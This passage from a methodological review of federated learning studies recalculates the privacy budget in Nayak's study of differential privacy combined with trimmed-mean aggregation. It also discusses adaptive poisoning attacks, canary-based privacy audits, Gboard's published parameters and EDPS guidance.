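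Nayak's introduction says that designers cannot assume the server is merely honest-but-curious, but the analysis assumes that it is. The noise would still protect participants from a malicious server, because they add it themselves, but such a server could ignore the trimmed mean and publish any model. Nayak also counts clipping as a limit on malicious updates, but participants do the clipping on their own machines, so a malicious participant can skip it.

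A defence may also rely on information the system does not have. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FLDetector, which predicts each participant's next update from its earlier ones and removes participants who deviate. The method cannot work on phones that take part once or twice, and secure aggregation would hide the updates it needs.

### 2. Recalculate ε for the whole run

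A stated ε should cover every round of training, and it should come with its δ and the unit it protects. Nayak's guarantee is for a whole participant, which is the stronger choice. The problem is the calculation. Over T rounds, with noise multiplier σ and a chance q of taking part in each round, the paper approximates

ε ≈ (q/σ) · √(2T · ln(1/δ))

With q = 1/20, σ = 0.2, T = 60 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives an ε of about 9.3. But q = 1/20 would mean that one participant takes part per round on average, leaving nothing to trim. All 20 send an update every round, so q is 1 and the formula gives 186. The formula also omits a term that dominates when there is little noise. The Rényi method described earlier includes that term and gives an ε of about 930.

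Nayak says that the formula is only for interpretation and that a real system should use a precise accounting method. Still, the error changes the meaning of the paper's main finding, that the combination loses its advantage over privacy alone as ε falls below about 10. When recalculated, that threshold is above 1,000. Even the highest noise level in the study, σ = 1.8, gives an ε of about 29 instead of 1. The combination therefore lost its advantage at noise levels far too low to provide meaningful privacy.

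### 3. Attack the complete system with someone who knows it

Sign flipping is a weak test of a robust rule. If every honest participant sends u and a fraction α of all participants sends −2u, the plain average is (1 − 3α)u. With 25% malicious participants, training still moves in the right direction, at a quarter of its normal speed. The direction reverses only when α exceeds one third, which fits Nayak's finding that the accuracy of plain averaging fell to 32% when 35% of participants were malicious.

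An attacker who knows the defences would instead send values that could pass for noise. Suppose Nayak's honest participants differ only in their noise, and the five malicious ones send values one standard deviation, or 0.6, below the honest average in every coordinate. The trimmed mean keeps some of these values and drops too many high ones, so it shifts down by about 0.27 per coordinate in every round.

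Khan and colleagues measured how much the choice of attack matters. They trained a model on clothing images, using a trimmed mean to combine updates, with 20% malicious participants and very uneven data. Accuracy fell from 86% without an attack to 59% under an attack that pushes against the average honest update, and to 51% under one that also fits the push to the data and makes it as large as the trimmed mean allows. They also attacked FLDetector by having malicious participants send the update the server predicted plus a small harmful change. In all but one of the settings tested, FLDetector missed at least some of these participants, and it often removed honest ones instead.

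Tests should also give attackers the same opportunities they would have in the actual deployment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that tests often exaggerate the danger to phone systems by letting the same attackers take part in every round. If the server picks 10% of phones at random each round, the chance that it picks a particular phone five times in a row is 0.001%. When they limited attackers to 1–10% of participants, chosen at random, several attacks that had looked reliable became unstable or visibly damaged the model. They tested plain averaging without privacy noise, so their results are little evidence about systems that combine both protections. A test for a consortium should still let attackers take part in every round.

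### 4. Audit what leaks

A privacy audit runs a membership inference attack and converts its success into a value of ε. If the attack detects a share t of members at a false-alarm rate r, the earlier limit on detection rates gives

ε ≥ ln((t − δ)/r)

Tramèr and colleagues reached a 7% detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which implies an ε of at least 4.2, ignoring sampling error. With poisoned data, they reached 59% at the same false-alarm rate, which implies an ε of at least 6.4, with the same caveat. An audit of a system that claims both protections should therefore include malicious participants who try to make others' data leak.

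Many audits retrain the model thousands of times, which is impractical when one run takes weeks and uses people's phones. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, found a way to audit the training run that produces the real model:

1. The auditor adds artificial participants, called canaries. Each has its own random direction and sends an update of the maximum permitted length in that direction whenever it takes part.
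2. After training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model.
3. For a direction that nobody used, this cosine is close to zero, with a variance of about 1/d. The auditor compares the canaries' cosines with that distribution.
4. The easier it is to tell the two apart, the higher the estimated ε.

The test of this method used a model that predicts the next word in Stack Overflow posts, with 341,000 real participants and 1,000 canaries. The canaries lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A variant of the method estimates what an observer could learn from the updates to the model in every round.

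| Proven upper limit on ε | Estimate from every round | Estimate from the final model only |
|---|---|---|
| None (no noise) | 45,800 | 4.6 |
| 300 | 382 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

The final model revealed far less than the full sequence of updates. The lower leakage figure applies only if nobody outside the server's protected software sees the intermediate models, which federated learning normally sends to participants.

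An audit can disprove a privacy claim or expose a programming error, but it cannot prove that a system is private. A low estimate means only that this attack did poorly. A high estimate also needs a margin of error, since the estimate of 382 exceeds a proven limit of 300. Andrew and colleagues therefore also report a 95% confidence lower bound on the true ε. With 1,000 canaries, this bound cannot be higher than 6.24, even if the attack identifies every canary, because 1,000 is too few to rule out an error rate of about 0.2%.

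Robust aggregation may also discard a canary's random update as an outlier, in which case the audit will find little leakage even if ordinary participants are exposed. The auditor should check how many canaries pass the filter and include some that resemble real updates.

The audit also has to test what can be learned by the observer participants want protection from. In Nayak's system, that is the server, which sees each noisy update separately. An update of the maximum length is five times as long as the standard deviation of the noise in its direction, so a server that suspects a hospital's update has a particular form could confirm this almost with certainty in a single round. Nayak did not run any privacy attack, so the study could not reveal this.

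### 5. Vary attackers, noise and heterogeneity together

A system may tolerate 20% malicious participants without noise and far fewer with it, so tests that change one factor at a time can miss the point where it fails. Nayak varied the noise and the malicious share separately. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both stayed close to normal accuracy while fewer than about 20% of participants were malicious. Beyond that, the trimmed mean declined more slowly than plain averaging, then failed near 30%, the share of values it trims from each end. Nayak did not repeat the malicious-share test at different noise levels, so the results do not show where the system fails as both increase.

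The comparison also lacks a result for private training without an attack. Turning each of the two defences on or off, with and without attackers, gives eight set-ups, and Nayak's table has five. Without the other three, readers cannot tell how much of the combination's poor accuracy comes from noise alone and how much from noise weakening the trimmed mean.

Nayak used only one degree of heterogeneity. When Khan and colleagues made participants' data less alike, the trimmed mean's accuracy on clothing images fell from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% with one. Accuracy under attack fell less, from 84% to 75%, when they divided the data with a common method that makes attackers easier to spot because it creates groups of participants with nearly identical data.

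For each combination, testers should report the accuracy for every class and every participant, including the worst-served tenth, and compare it with the accuracy those participants could achieve alone. Nayak's F1 score shows a failure that accuracy doesn't, but it pools all 20 participants, so a hospital that the model serves badly could go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging results over the last 10% of rounds and reporting how much they vary, because an attack may succeed in one round and fail in the next. Nayak averages results over the last five rounds, which is better than reporting the best round.

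### What one simulated attack leaves open

A simple attack can show that a defence fails, but surviving it is weak evidence that the defence works. Nayak's study supports only the conclusion that, on this artificial task, trimming helped against sign flipping and noise removed most of the benefit. It did not test backdoors, and it leaves adaptive and colluding attackers to future work. The data are also much simpler than real bank or hospital records, and fraud usually makes up far less than 30% of transactions. A consortium would have to repeat the test on its own data, with enough runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

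### What operators disclose

Google has published unusually detailed privacy parameters for its Gboard keyboard. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report ε between 4.49 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for more than twenty models. A model for Portugal, which had the smallest population (about 830,000 devices), had the weakest guarantee. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) lists later models, with ε of 4.84 for English, 5.73 for Spanish in Argentina and 11.58 for Spanish in Mexico.

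Xu and colleagues also answer most of the questions in the second check. The guarantee covers one complete training run, including the intermediate models, and protects everything on one device, so a person with two phones gets less protection. It depends on the server adding the noise correctly, and the figures leave out the privacy loss from tuning the training settings and choosing the final version. Other operators could use these answers as a template, though an ε of 13.69 is a weak formal guarantee.

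Much less information is available about poisoning. Xu and colleagues state that a phone that breaks the rules cannot weaken the privacy of phones that follow them, but they do not say how many rule-breaking phones the model can withstand. Allouah and colleagues call robustness in commercial keyboards "unaddressed". That may go too far, because Gboard clips every update and averages thousands of them, which limits what one phone can do. Allouah and colleagues also write that Suliman and Leith reproduced a backdoor attack on Gboard at production scale, but Suliman and Leith reconstructed typed text from simulated updates and did not plant a backdoor.

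The available software shows the same imbalance. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, all of which offer at least one privacy technique. Only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, are listed with a robust aggregation rule. An operator may also have defences it does not disclose.

### European guidance

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #1/2025*, written with Spain's data protection authority, advises organisations not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous. They should assess, case by case and from the start of a project, whether someone could extract personal data from either. The EDPS considers this difficult and, in most cases, perhaps impossible, but wants safeguards wherever extraction is feasible.

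The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) guidance suggests that servers look for outliers among the updates to detect poisoning. It also recommends secure aggregation, but doesn't mention that this would hide those updates from the server. It suggests that servers ask participants for statistics about their data to judge its quality. Such statistics can reveal private information, so a system that claims differential privacy has to count them towards ε. The guidance does not set a maximum ε or prescribe tests, and it is not a formal EDPS policy position.

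### Common errors

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning, and most of the errors below come from their review.

- **Quoting ε for one round.** With Nayak's noise, one round has an ε of about 35, and all 60 have about 930.
- **Testing only on small, easy images.** About 30% of the papers used only MNIST. FLDetector caught every malicious participant on MNIST and none on the harder and more varied FEMNIST.
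- **Giving all participants similar data.** About half of the papers did this.
- **Using weak attacks.** About 40% relied on simple ones such as random noise, flipped labels or flipped signs.
- **Training too slowly.** About 40% had participants take a single gradient step per round. Training then needs many more rounds, which gives attackers more chances and makes them look more dangerous than they would be under federated averaging.
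- **Ignoring scale.** Only 24% tested a system with many devices, of which a few take part in each round.
- **Reporting only average accuracy.** Just 4% gave results for individual participants.
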